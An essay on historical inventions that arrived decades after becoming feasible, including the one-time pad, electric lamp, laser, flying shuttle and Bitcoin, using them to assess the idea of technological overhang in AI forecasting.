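# Technologies that arrived decades after they became possible, and what they say about technological overhang

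## What it means to say a technology came late

Some technologies appear long after people had everything they needed to make them. Economists and historians of technology collect such cases to learn what holds invention back. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) also use them, because a capability that could have come earlier might also come suddenly. Much of the argument depends on an invention's *ingredients*, meaning the materials, tools, methods and knowledge it needs, and on how long a complete set of them can go unused.

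The one-time pad is a cipher in which the sender combines each character of a message with a character from a random key and uses the key only once. Nobody can break it if both sides follow the rules. It needs little beyond paper and some way to send the message, and commercial telegraph lines were running by the mid-1840s. Yet the American banker Frank Miller first described it in 1882, and Gilbert Vernam and Joseph Mauborgne reinvented it in 1917, according to Crypto Museum's *One-Time Pad*. Magnesium diboride is a superconductor, which means that it carries electric current with no resistance when cooled below a certain temperature, in this case about 39 K (−234 °C). Chemists had known the compound for almost half a century before anyone noticed its superconductivity in 2001, as *Superconductivity of magnesium diboride* (2015) recounts, and Physics Today (2001) noted that the black powder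 was sold off the shelf for less than two dollars a gram.

### Four dates

Both look decades late, but the length of a delay depends on which two of four dates are compared: when somebody could have built a working example, when somebody could have built a useful one, when somebody wanted it, and when somebody made it. People who disagree about a delay are often just comparing different pairs of dates.

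The dates for the incandescent lamp are far apart. Humphry Davy made a strip of platinum glow with battery current in 1802. Frederick de Moleyns patented an incandescent lamp in Britain in 1841, and by 1860 Joseph Swan was heating strips of carbonised paper inside glass bulbs. None of these devices gave light for long or cheaply. The pumps of the time left enough air in the bulb to destroy a carbon filament, and battery current was expensive. Hermann Sprengel's mercury pump of 1865 allowed a much better vacuum, and dynamos made current cheaper in the 1870s. Thomas Edison's carbonised cotton thread burned for about half a day in October 1879, and the bamboo filaments that followed lasted more than a thousand hours. Demand existed before nearly all of this, since gas companies had been selling light in London since the 1810s.

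An invention is *technically feasible* once a skilled team of the time could have built a working example, even if it was useless or nobody wanted it. The *delay* is the number of years from then until someone built one. Both dates must refer to the same invention. For the electric lamp, counting from de Moleyns's patent in 1841 to Edison in 1879 gives 38 years, but this confuses a bulb that glows with one that can light a room night after night. The glowing wire alone had almost no delay, because Alessandro Volta had announced the battery only in 1800. The delay for the durable lamp was about fourteen years, counting from Sprengel's pump.

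The date a technology became feasible is a judgement about what people could have done, rather than a recorded fact. A single date hides how uncertain that judgement is, so it helps to give two. The *earliest plausible date* is when a skilled team could have succeeded, under favourable assumptions and with some luck. The *straightforward date* is when several independent teams would probably have succeeded. A delay is always longer when counted from the earliest plausible date, sometimes by decades.

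The straightforward date for the durable lamp must be close to 1879, because Swan was showing audiences in the north of England his own carbon-filament lamp that same year. This is a case of *multiple invention*, in which two or more people independently make the same invention at about the same time. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on an economics blog, gives the telephone, calculus, evolution and colour photography as other examples. Multiple invention suggests that the ingredients had only recently become available. If they had been available for centuries, two people would have had to come upon them in the same few years by chance.

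### When a wait needs explaining

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, is known partly for an essay asking why the world waited so long for the bicycle. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (Roots of Progress), he asks which delays call for explanation. In his model, an invention will not happen until it is technically possible and there is a market for it.

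Whether a technology is technically possible can depend on science (no antibiotics before the germ theory), components (no aeroplane before the internal combustion engine), materials (no skyscraper before cheap steel girders) or manufacturing methods, such as the precision machining behind a bicycle's chain and bearings. It also needs a market, which means that somebody will pay the price at which a maker can supply it. Without a market, an invention doesn't spread and may not even leave a record. Crawford's example is Korean movable type, which came before Gutenberg's.

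Crawford also counts something as an invention only if it solves the whole problem reliably enough for practical use. Early threshing machines broke down too often and early light bulbs burned out too quickly, so he classes them as prototypes. By his definition, the light bulb's delay began only once a durable bulb was possible and somebody would buy it, so the earlier decades of short-lived bulbs don't count towards it.

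Crawford expects a delay even after both conditions hold. Somebody has to have the idea, get free of other projects, find money and helpers, and work through the failures. The length of the delay depends on the total research effort in the world, how fast researchers communicate, how large the opportunity is, and whether the invention is taboo. He compares inventors to molecules in a gas, whose individual paths are random but whose aggregate behavior is predictable.

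Another way to put this is in terms of a *hazard rate*, the chance per year that something not yet found will be found. If the rate for an invention is a steady 2 per cent, the average wait is fifty years, and the chance that nobody has found it after fifty years is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. At a rate of 10 per cent, that chance drops to about 0.5 per cent. So a fifty-year delay is unremarkable when few people are looking for the invention, but very strange when many are. Crawford's four factors are, in effect, the things that raise or lower the rate.

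He considers a wait of years normal for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for anything earlier. The fifty-odd years between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's do not surprise him, and the bicycle's delay no longer does either. He writes that he cannot immediately think of a gap the model fails to explain. A reader replied under the post that this is a weakness, since social context can explain any delay. The objection seems fair for the softer factors but weaker for the technical condition, which historians can check case by case.

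The model is also limited as a forecasting tool. Crawford wants to know whether a delay is unusual, but a forecaster needs to know how long a technology can go unbuilt once its ingredients exist. A forty-year delay matters to the forecaster even if it is ordinary, because someone could have built the technology sooner.

### Which ingredient starts the count

The length of a delay depends heavily on which ingredient one counts from. George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft with separate means of lift and propulsion in 1799, 104 years before the Wright brothers' flight in 1903. Marginal Revolution counts from the arrival of engines with enough power for their weight, around 1880, and puts the earliest feasible date in the late 1880s, which shortens the delay to roughly fifteen years.

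The engine here is a *missing part*, an ingredient whose absence explains an apparent delay and is easy to overlook in hindsight. Crawford was similarly puzzled that flag-based messaging systems came into use only in the late 1700s, since flags are ancient and navies badly needed to send messages between ships. Then he read an essay by the historian Anton Howes and realised that a crew needs a telescope to make out the details of a distant flag. The telescope dates from 1608, so the delay was less than two centuries rather than millennia.

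This reasoning is sound, but it can be abused. Every invention has some precursor that came shortly before it, and a historian who always counts from the latest one will conclude that nothing was ever late. Historians can test for this by asking whether a skilled team would have failed without the supposed missing part. Edison's lamp would have failed without a good vacuum pump. Vernam's cipher ran on teleprinter tape, but a clerk can work a one-time pad with a pencil, so the teleprinter is a poor starting point for measuring the one-time pad's delay.

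### Three meanings of "overhang"

An *overhang* is a stock of ready ingredients that people could put to use quickly once one missing idea or permission arrives. The term comes from AI forecasting, where it first referred to computers. In an early use, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that hardware was far ahead of AI theory. Processors at the time ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, and nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking. Getting AI right could therefore produce a sudden jump in capability. He also suspected a subtler overhang in experimental data that humans had gathered but not used efficiently.

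The standard definition of *hardware overhang* is now close to the one in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), which applies the term when developers finish the software for powerful AI systems only after the world has enough computers to run many of them. Once one such system exists, many more can follow immediately. If the software comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes algorithms that suddenly use existing machines far better. It cites a 2010 report by a US presidential advisory council on a production-planning problem that computers could solve 43 million times faster after fifteen years. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

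Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that its author's friends gave different answers when asked what the term meant. The author would prefer people to define the term each time or drop it, and suggests that the best candidate definition is how much developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

In the broader sense, a technology came late if its ingredients, of whatever kind, existed long before the idea for it. This covers the one-time pad as well as the computer. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions a hardware overhang and a "content overhang", the store of human writing that a machine could absorb once it could read. One participant thought both were probably used up already. A technology can also be late because it was not allowed.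 AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a five-year ban on AI progress during which chips keep improving, so that developers could leap ahead when it ended. It reviews several hundred graphs of past technologies and finds no good precedent.

In 2026 AI companies gave "overhang" a third meaning, in which the capability already exists but users have yet to catch up with it. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the idea kept coming up at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used "model overhang" in much the same sense, according to NDTV's *Focus Will Shift From Hype To Real-World Use For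 AI In 2026*.

OpenAI also tried to measure the overhang in *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), by counting the reasoning tokens (units of text a model produces while working towards an answer) used by subscribers to one paid plan. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. Across more than seventy countries, the leading ones used three times as many per person as the lagging ones. Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) accordingly describes the overhang as a gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else.

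The gap was first defined as one between machines and people, but the figures compare people with other people. The report acknowledges that its measure is an imperfect proxy and argues that it understates the true gap. The measure might equally overstate the gap, since heavy users may have harder problems to solve. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product does not yet clearly fit a market. If he is right, Crawford's market condition has not been met and the users are not late.

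### Why forecasters care

The first two meanings matter most for prediction. Forecasters usually watch inputs such as chips, data, money and published methods, and expect a capability to arrive when these reach some level. But if the inputs have been sufficient for twenty years and only an idea is missing, the capability can arrive without any recent change in them. It may then be a *discontinuity*, a sudden advance equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate.

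Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, worked through what this would mean for AI. They began from a common argument of the time, that cheap computing power on the scale of a human brain would bring human-level AI within a couple of decades. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarises their reply. If software is the easy part, the first human-level AI will appear when hardware is barely good enough. It will need the largest machine its makers can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies. If software is the hard part, progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, and ten thousand researchers working for one year probably cannot match a thousand working for ten. Hardware keeps improving in the meantime, so by the time the final insight arrives, there is enough computing power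 to run many copies at once. Shulman and Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for an AI that arrives both late and smoothly.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that researchers would not leave useful hardware idle, so any AI that showed promise would already be running on nearly as much hardware as its makers could get. This is persuasive if promise shows early and grows gradually. Sandberg worries about the other case, in which performance disappoints for decades until the right insights come together. By then, he notes, few institutions would have kept up precautions against something that had long looked so unlikely. How seriously to take that case depends on how often inventions have gone unmade when everything they required was available, and people who have studied the history of invention disagree about this.

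## The view that good ideas can go unused for decades

The economist Alex Tabarrok supplied much of the vocabulary for this view. In a 2010 post on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that some ideas are ahead of their time, such as Charles Babbage's mechanical computer and Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter, while others are of their time, and several people have them at once. He thought people had paid too little attention to ideas *behind their time*, which somebody could have had much earlier.

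One of his examples is experimental economics, which tests theories by watching people trade and bargain under controlled conditions. Adam Smith could have run such experiments in the eighteenth century, but the field took off only in the 1960s, with Vernon Smith. Another example is the film effect in which the action freezes while the viewpoint swings around it. It needs only several cameras that fire at the same moment from different angles, yet film-makers rarely used it before *The Matrix* in 1999.

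Tabarrok's most important example is the randomised clinical trial, in which a researcher decides by chance who gets a treatment and then compares the two groups. Chance matters because a doctor who picks the patients may give the new remedy to those likely to recover anyway. Tabarrok can imagine Aristotle or one of his students recommending the method, and thinks it would have changed the world. Athenians of Aristotle's day already picked jurors by lot, using a machine built for the purpose. In a book published in 1648, the Flemish physician Jan Baptista van Helmont challenged his rivals to divide several hundred sick people by lot and count the funerals in each group, but nobody accepted.

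On the other hand, researchers in agriculture, medicine, education and social policy all began to use randomised trials within a few years of one another in the 1920s, which suggests that something had recently changed. Statistics is the obvious candidate, since R. A. Fisher and others were then working out how often chance alone would produce a given difference between groups. If a remedy saves nearly everybody, counting deaths is enough to show that it works. But to detect reliably that a treatment cuts deaths from 30 to 25 per cent, a researcher needs more than a thousand patients in each group and some way to tell a real effect from luck. So crude trials were perhaps two thousand years late, but the kind that modern medicine relies on was much less overdue. Ziliak (2011) also disputes that good experiments have to be randomised. If he is right, doing without randomisation did less harm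 than Tabarrok supposes.

Tabarrok also suggested that such ideas might be hard to establish because anyone who proposes one has to explain why, if it is so good, nobody has done it already. The faster people find good ideas, the stronger this objection is. Suppose an investor gives a proposal even odds of being sound, then learns that it has been possible but unused for fifty years. If people take up sound ideas at a rate of 10 per cent a year and never take up unsound ones, the investor's confidence should drop to about 0.5 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it should drop only to about 27 per cent. So people who believe that good ideas get found quickly will be the least willing to consider old, unused ones, which helps to keep them unused.

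Tabarrok now thinks that ideas far behind their time are rare, as he wrote on Marginal Revolution in 2026 after reading Brian Potter's survey of inventions. People who think good ideas can go unused for decades have proposed several causes for the cases that do occur.

### The maser and the laser

Sometimes an invention requires knowledge from two groups of people who have little contact with each other. The standard example is the maser, which amplifies microwaves (short radio waves of the kind used in radar) and was the forerunner of the laser.

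In 1916 Albert Einstein worked out that a photon, a particle of light or other radiation, can make a molecule in a high-energy state release a second, identical photon, a process called *stimulated emission*. A molecule in the low-energy state absorbs the photon instead, so a material amplifies radiation only if more of its molecules are in the high state than the low one, a condition called *population inversion*. Heating the material cannot achieve this, because the ratio of high-state to low-state molecules at temperature T is e^(−E/kT), which is always less than one. Here E is the energy gap between the states and k is a constant. Somebody has to separate the excited molecules from the rest or pump energy into them in some other way. If the excited molecules then pass through a cavity with reflecting walls, the radiation passes through them repeatedly and builds up into a steady wave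 of very pure frequency. Radio engineers were already making oscillators in a similar way in the 1910s, by feeding an amplifier's output back into it.

In April 1951, while sitting in a square in Washington, Charles Townes saw how to combine stimulated emission with a resonator to make an amplifier. Townes (1993) wrote in *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences* that none of the individual ideas was new. Engineers knew all about resonators and amplifiers but had never heard of stimulated emission, while physicists in the field knew about it but had little interest in amplifiers. Townes was a physicist who had spent the war working on radar.

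Other physicists found the idea of the maser hard to accept even after Charles Townes had explained it. Niels Bohr and John von Neumann objected that his ammonia molecules crossed the cavity in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so by the uncertainty principle their emission should be spread over a wide range of frequencies. Townes said an engineer would not have worried, because engineers knew that amplification with enough feedback gives a sharp frequency. Von Neumann argued with him at a cocktail party, walked away, and came back fifteen minutes later to say that Townes was right. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Charles Hard Townes*, two senior colleagues at Columbia University, Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, told him to stop wasting money. His student James Gordon got the maser working in April 1954.

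The maser seems to have arrived at most a few years after its ingredients were available, although the same biography reports that many who worked on it thought it could have come at any time in the 1920s, 1930s or 1940s. Joseph Weber in Maryland and Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov in Moscow had much the same idea within a year or so of Townes. Townes pointed out that all of them were microwave spectroscopists, who studied molecules with equipment left over from wartime radar. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound first demonstrated population inversion only in 1950, according to a timeline by the American Institute of Physics, and Townes heard about a better way of focusing a beam of molecules just a month before his idea.

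The laser, which does the same thing with light, is a better case because it doesn't need radar parts. Whinnery writes in *Interactions Between the Science and Technology of Lasers* that the technology of the 1930s was good enough for some kinds, such as the helium-neon laser, a gas-filled tube with mirrors. According to the optics society Optica, experiments in the 1920s had confirmed stimulated emission, and the Russian physicist Valentin Fabrikant proposed using it to amplify light in 1939 but did not pursue the idea. The American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea* likewise says scientists of the 1930s had the theory and the optical techniques, but "nothing pushed these together".

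Whinnery thinks part of the reason was psychological. In radio, every step to a higher frequency had been difficult, so people expected light to be harder still. In 1957 Townes realised that visible light would be easier than the far infrared, because opticians already knew how to handle it. He still needed a suitable resonator, and his brother-in-law Arthur Schawlow suggested a pair of facing mirrors. Opticians had used this device for generations, and Townes knew it well but "somehow" had not thought of it.

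The laser was hard to build even after Schawlow and Townes published the recipe in 1958. Teams at half a dozen laboratories tried. Potassium vapour attacked the seals on Townes's glass tubes, a group at Westinghouse could not get enough energy into a ruby, and a Bell Labs team at first could not get helium and neon to work. Theodore Maiman succeeded with a ruby in May 1960, and the helium-neon laser followed later that year. A team in the 1930s would have had no recipe and no competing teams. The 1930s therefore look like the laser's earliest plausible date, and its straightforward date was around 1960. It is still reasonable to ask, as Townes does in *The first laser*, why nobody had invented lasers by 1930 and what else people might be missing now.

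### The flying shuttle

Divided expertise cannot explain why the flying shuttle came so late, since inventing it required only knowledge of weaving. A weaver raises every other lengthwise thread and passes a shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, through the gap by hand. In 1733 John Kay added a wooden box at each side of the loom to catch the shuttle, and a string and handle so that the weaver could jerk it across at speed. Anton Howes, in *Is Innovation in Human Nature*, describes the additions as "some wood and some string". Kay used them to weave wool, which had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. Howes quotes the inventor Bennet Woodcroft, who wrote that millions of skilled workers had passed the shuttle by hand for more than five thousand years.

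Howes argues that it never occurred to them to change it. He believes that people pick up the habit of improving things from others who have it, and that those without this "improving mentality" never even consider whether a change would be worthwhile. At a conference he attended, the name tags kept flipping over to their blank side. Everyone wanted to know who they were talking to, but only one person out of hundreds wrote their name on the back. A comment under the essay cites a survey in which 6 per cent of British respondents reported modifying or inventing a product in the previous three years. If Howes is right, an invention's hazard rate depends on how many people are trying to improve a process, and hardly at all on how many carry it out.

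Woodcroft's figure of five thousand years is an exaggeration, at least for Europe. Kay's boxes sit at either end of the swinging frame of a horizontal loom, which European weavers had used only since about the eleventh century. That still leaves a delay of roughly seven hundred years in a major industry. Crawford finds the shuttle's delay more compelling than the bicycle's because anyone could have predicted that faster weaving would pay.

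It's less clear that nobody had thought of the flying shuttle earlier. Howes describes several legal and social barriers to it, although Crawford's list of late inventions on The Roots of Progress summarises Howes as finding none. The device was technically illegal because it saved labour, competitors pirated the patent at once, and angry weavers threatened Kay's property and life until he left for France. Howes takes this as evidence that Kay had no special incentive to invent it. But the same hostility could have stopped less stubborn weavers, or led them to keep an improvement quiet.

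The shortage of yarn may also have mattered. Economic Historian's *A Myth of Machines* recounts the traditional story that a weaver with a flying shuttle needed as much yarn as five to eight people could spin, though it treats this as a foundation myth. If the story is even roughly true, spinning limited how much cloth anyone could make, and a faster loom was worth less than it seems until inventors patented better spinning machines in 1769. Howes's account is simpler than these alternatives, and the conference story makes it believable, but the absence of any mention in the records is consistent with all of them.

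### How Bitcoin works

Inattention explains Bitcoin even less well, because able people wanted something like it and worked on it for years. Digital money is difficult because anyone can copy a file, so the owner of a coin could spend it twice. A bank can prevent this by keeping the records, and DigiCash, a digital cash company of the 1990s, relied on a central authority in this way. Bitcoin, which somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described in a 2008 paper, lets computers that do not trust one another keep the records together.

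Bitcoin's basic tool is the *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, in this case 256 binary digits. The same data always give the same number, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows how to find data that will produce a chosen number except by trying one input after another. The network's computers gather payments into *blocks*, and each block includes the hash of the block before it. Altering an old payment changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next block.

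A *digital signature* proves that a coin's owner has approved a payment. Only the owner's secret key can produce the signature, but anybody can check it with the matching key that the owner publishes. This prevents theft, but it doesn't stop the owner from signing the same coin over to two people.

To decide which of those two payments counts, the computers need to agree on which came first. They do this with *proof of work*, a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. A computer that wants to add a block keeps changing a spare number in it until the block's hash falls below a target. If the target requires the first 40 binary digits to be zeros, each attempt has a 1 in 2^40 chance of success, so the computer needs about 1.1 trillion attempts on average. Everyone else can check the answer by computing one hash. The software adjusts the target so that somebody succeeds about every ten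 minutes, and the winner receives newly created coins.

Sometimes two computers finish at nearly the same moment, briefly creating two versions of the record. Each computer works on the version it heard of first. Once somebody extends one version, it represents more work, and everyone switches to it under the *longest-chain rule*. Nakamoto illustrated the rule with generals who have to agree on a time to attack but hear proposals in different orders. Each general begins a proof of work on the first proposal he hears, and switches if a longer chain for another proposal reaches him. After two hours there should be a chain of twelve ten-minute proofs. Any general can tell from its difficulty that most of the available computing power went into it.

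To take back a payment, an attacker has to build a rival chain that leaves it out and overtakes the honest chain. If the attacker has a share q of the computing power, where q is less than a half, and is z blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is (q/(1−q))^z. An attacker six blocks behind has about a 1 in 530,000 chance with a tenth of the power, and about a 1 in 160 chance with three tenths. An attacker with more than half the power is certain to succeed eventually, so the system depends on honest participants having the majority of the computing power.

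### Why nobody built it sooner

The essayist Gwern, in *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better* (2011), argued that everything Bitcoin needed had been available for years, including the key ideas. These are the main ingredients he dates:

| Ingredient | Use in Bitcoin | Date | Years before the 2008 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | Signatures | 1976 | 32 |
| Hash tree | Summarising many payments in one hash | 1979 | 29 |
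| Cryptographic timestamps | Proving the order of records | 1991 | 17 |
| Proof of work, proposed against junk email | Making new blocks costly | 1992–93 | 15–16 |
| Hashcash | A proof of work based on hashes | 1997 | 11 |
| Modern peer-to-peer networks | Sharing blocks without a central server | from 1999 | 9 |
| SHA-256 | The particular hash function | 2001 | 7 |

The last entry matters least because Bitcoin could have used the older hash function SHA-1, which dates from 1995. The delay was therefore about a decade if peer-to-peer networks were essential, and longer if an older system such as Usenet, which had been passing messages between computers since 1980, would have been enough.

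Bitcoin's block headers are small enough that a modem of the early 1990s could have downloaded a day's worth in about seven seconds. Nakamoto estimated that a header, the part of a block that links it to the chain, takes about 80 bytes. At one block every ten minutes, a year's headers take 80 × 6 × 24 × 365 = 4,204,800 bytes, or 4.2 MB, which is under 12 kilobytes a day. Gwern notes that a smaller hash would reduce this and that a block every twenty minutes would halve it.

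The estimate leaves out the payments, which take up far more room. A simple payment needs roughly 250 bytes, so one payment a second would add nearly 8 GB a year, far too much for a home computer of that time. Gwern answers that ordinary users would have handed the full record over to specialised servers sooner than they did, and that investors had plenty of money to pay for those servers during the first internet boom. That seems right for a small currency. Bitcoin was technically feasible in the 1990s with a few thousand payments a day, but not as a currency for the general public.

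Gwern attributes the delay to experts finding the solution ugly. The network must always use more computing power than attackers to stay secure. Everyone can see every payment. Nakamoto offered no proof that the system handled all the awkward cases, and the limit of 21 million coins looks arbitrary. Gwern thinks cryptographers avoided anything like Bitcoin because they prefer efficient systems with provable guarantees. When Nakamoto announced Bitcoin on a cryptography mailing list, readers objected that it would not scale and that it left too much unspecified. The cryptographer Ben Laurie later wrote that, as far as he could see, nothing had changed since 1999 to make such a system work. He meant this as a criticism, but it supports Gwern's claim that the parts were old.

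Gwern borrows the phrase "worse is better" from the programmer Richard Gabriel, who used it to describe crude designs that spread because they are simple and get improved later. Bitcoin was less elegant than DigiCash, but it didn't depend on a company. DigiCash ended when its company failed, while Bitcoin could keep running until more people started using it.

Two people who had worked on the problem disagreed. Nick Szabo, who had devised a similar scheme called bit gold in 1998, said that Bitcoin was a complex system of interacting parts and could not be reduced to a list of cryptographic features. He thought the biggest obstacle was that nearly everyone who heard the general idea considered it a bad one. He knew of only three people before Nakamoto who liked it enough to pursue it seriously: himself, Wei Dai and Hal Finney. Libertarians might have been sympathetic, but many believed that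 money must have some value of its own. Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, who had worked at DigiCash, had been trying on and off for fifteen years to invent a decentralised payment system, and was not sure it was possible until Bitcoin succeeded.

Gwern accepts that views about money probably played a part, but notes that Nakamoto's method would also have worked for uses such as secure timestamps or domain names. He dismisses the technical differences between bit gold and Bitcoin as minor.

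One of these differences looks important. In a system where the majority of computers decides who owns what, an attacker can set up thousands of machines, or pretend to, and outvote everybody else. Nakamoto tied each computer's influence to its proof of work, so that gaining extra votes required more computing power. Proof of work had existed since the early 1990s as a way to deter junk email, but using it to count votes was a new idea, and Bitcoin would not have been safe without it. Wilcox-O'Hearn's experience also counts against the argument from taste, since he wanted the result and knew the tools but still did not find it in fifteen years.

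### Is a list of parts a design?

Bonneau and Miller (2014), whom *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better* quotes, went further than Gwern and concluded that a version of Bitcoin was possible even before the discovery of public-key cryptography in 1976. They designed a currency that uses only hash functions. In schemes of this kind, the owner of a coin holds a secret whose hash is already public. To spend the coin, the owner first publishes a hash of the secret combined with the payment details, and reveals the secret only once that commitment is safely in the record.

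Bonneau and Miller's result does show that one of Gwern's ingredients was unnecessary. But they already knew how Bitcoin worked and were looking for a way to do without one part of it, which is much easier than inventing the whole. A team in 1975 would also have had no public computer network to run it on. The result is evidence about which parts the design requires, but only weak evidence about how likely anyone was to think of it.

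Crawford's *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”* argues that anyone who says an invention could have come much earlier must check every part, material and manufacturing process, because any small detail can turn out to be crucial. Bitcoin is a stronger case than most by this standard, because software needs no machined parts or refined metals, and anyone can test whether a computer from 1999 could run a small version.

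Checking when the parts became available can't settle how hard it was to see that they belonged together. It makes more sense to leave that insight out when dating feasibility, because if it counted as an ingredient, the last ingredient would always arrive on the day somebody thought of it, and no invention would ever be late. The next question is how long people who wanted the result took to find the insight. Szabo and Gwern could agree on the dates in the table and still disagree about that.

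Wei Dai, whose 1998 proposal Nakamoto cited, said that if nobody had created PayPal, somebody would soon have made something almost identical, but that without Nakamoto, another Bitcoin might not have appeared for another decade. If this rough estimate is treated as an average wait of ten years, the chance of someone inventing Bitcoin in any given year, if nobody had done so already, was about 10 per cent. At that rate, there was about a one in three chance that the ingredients would go unused for ten years or more.

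## The view that inventions come soon after they become possible

Wei Dai guessed that the world might have waited another ten years for somebody else to invent Bitcoin. We don't have to guess for many other inventions, because somebody else made them at about the same time. People who think inventions come soon after they become possible rely heavily on these cases. They also argue that many long delays turn out to be shorter once a historian finds the necessary part that was missing.

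### Counting inventions that people made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. According to Kelly (2010), they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to the railway. Given railways and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to the summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

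The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 cases of multiple discovery by 1961, although *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) puts the number at 264. Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. He noted that this theory was itself a multiple discovery, since Macaulay, Engels, Einstein and many others had all thought of it.

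Merton even suggested that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him calling this hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". One of his arguments, which Brooke finds among the more plausible, is that scientists worry a great deal about priority. They would hardly do so unless rivals were often close behind, so rivals would probably have made many of the single discoveries too if the winner had not announced first. This may well be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because even a discovery with one discoverer counts in its favour if rivals gave up when they heard the news.

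In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy raises a simpler problem with these lists, which is that they show only that several people can have the same idea. Ogburn and Thomas did not list the inventions that nobody duplicated, so their 150 cases could be most of the important inventions of five centuries or a tiny fraction of them.

Brian Potter, whose later survey of delays Tabarrok was responding to, tried to supply the missing total. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), he took Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and kept the entries from 1800 to 1970, about 190 in all. He then looked for other people who had worked on each one, and sorted what he found into three categories:

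- **Descriptions.** Somebody else described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs made one, but he probably never built it and the materials of the time would almost certainly have defeated him.
- **Serious efforts.** Somebody else tried to build it on roughly the right principle. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, as Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later did, but failed.
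- **Successes and near-successes.** Somebody else got it to work or came close, as Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both did with the jet engine.

Potter left out work that was plainly derivative. Thomas Hancock, for instance, began making vulcanised rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55 per cent) had a multiple of some kind, and 72 (38 per cent) had at least two successes or near-successes. The share varied little between 1800 and 1970, or between mechanical, chemical, electrical and medical inventions. Potter's main conclusion is that the ideas behind inventions are often fairly obvious to people of the time.

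Some of his classifications are judgement calls, as he says himself, and it is often impossible to know whether one inventor had heard of another. But his sample includes the inventions that nobody duplicated, so it gives the percentage that were multiples, which can be used to estimate how long inventions take to arrive.

### From multiples to waiting times

Suppose that once an invention is feasible, potential inventors succeed independently of one another, at a combined rate of h per year (the hazard rate). The chance that nobody has succeeded after t years is e^(−ht), and the average wait for the first success is 1/h years.

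Suppose the other competitors keep working for w years after the first success, until the news reaches them, and that losing one competitor barely changes the combined rate of success, h. The chance that at least one of them also succeeds in that time is 1 − e^(−hw). A high h makes multiples common and waits short. If multiples are common, h must be high, unless w is very long.

Setting 1 − e^(−hw) equal to Potter's figure of 0.38 makes hw about 0.48. If inventors typically work unaware of one another for five years, h is about 0.095 and the average wait is about ten and a half years. At that rate, fewer than one invention in a hundred would still be unmade fifty years after becoming feasible. This is the best argument that long delays are rare.

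But nobody has measured the window w, and the estimated wait is always about 2.1 times as long. A two-year window implies an average wait of four years, and a 20-year window implies 42. Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* says that most of Ogburn and Thomas's cases fell within the same decade, which would make five years a reasonable guess for w, but some of Potter's examples are much more spread out. Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, and Samuel Morse began work on his in 1832, apparently without knowing of Salvá or of several people in between. Counting near-successes as successes also raises the percentage, which makes the estimated wait too short.

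The calculation also assumes that every invention has the same h. Suppose half of them are obvious, with a rate of 25 per cent a year, and half are obscure, with a rate of 1 per cent. With a five-year window, about 71 per cent of the obvious inventions and 5 per cent of the obscure ones would be multiples. The overall share would still be 38 per cent, but the average wait would be 52 years, because the obvious inventions would take four years on average and the obscure ones a hundred. A high share of multiples is therefore good evidence that many inventions come quickly, but it is very little evidence about the slowest ones, which are the ones that matter for an overhang.

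Some evidence suggests that rates do vary this much. If every discovery had the same rate and the same window, the number of people who made each one would follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent chance events produce, and large groups of discoverers would be very rare. In a 1978 analysis that appears in his *Select Publication Abstracts*, the psychologist Dean Simonton found that a Poisson distribution fitted the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas well. Li and colleagues found too many large groups to fit a Poisson distribution, both in Merton's list and in three other collections, including one of protein structures. The excess would be expected if a few problems attract far more people than the rest, but discoverers who influence one another could also produce it.

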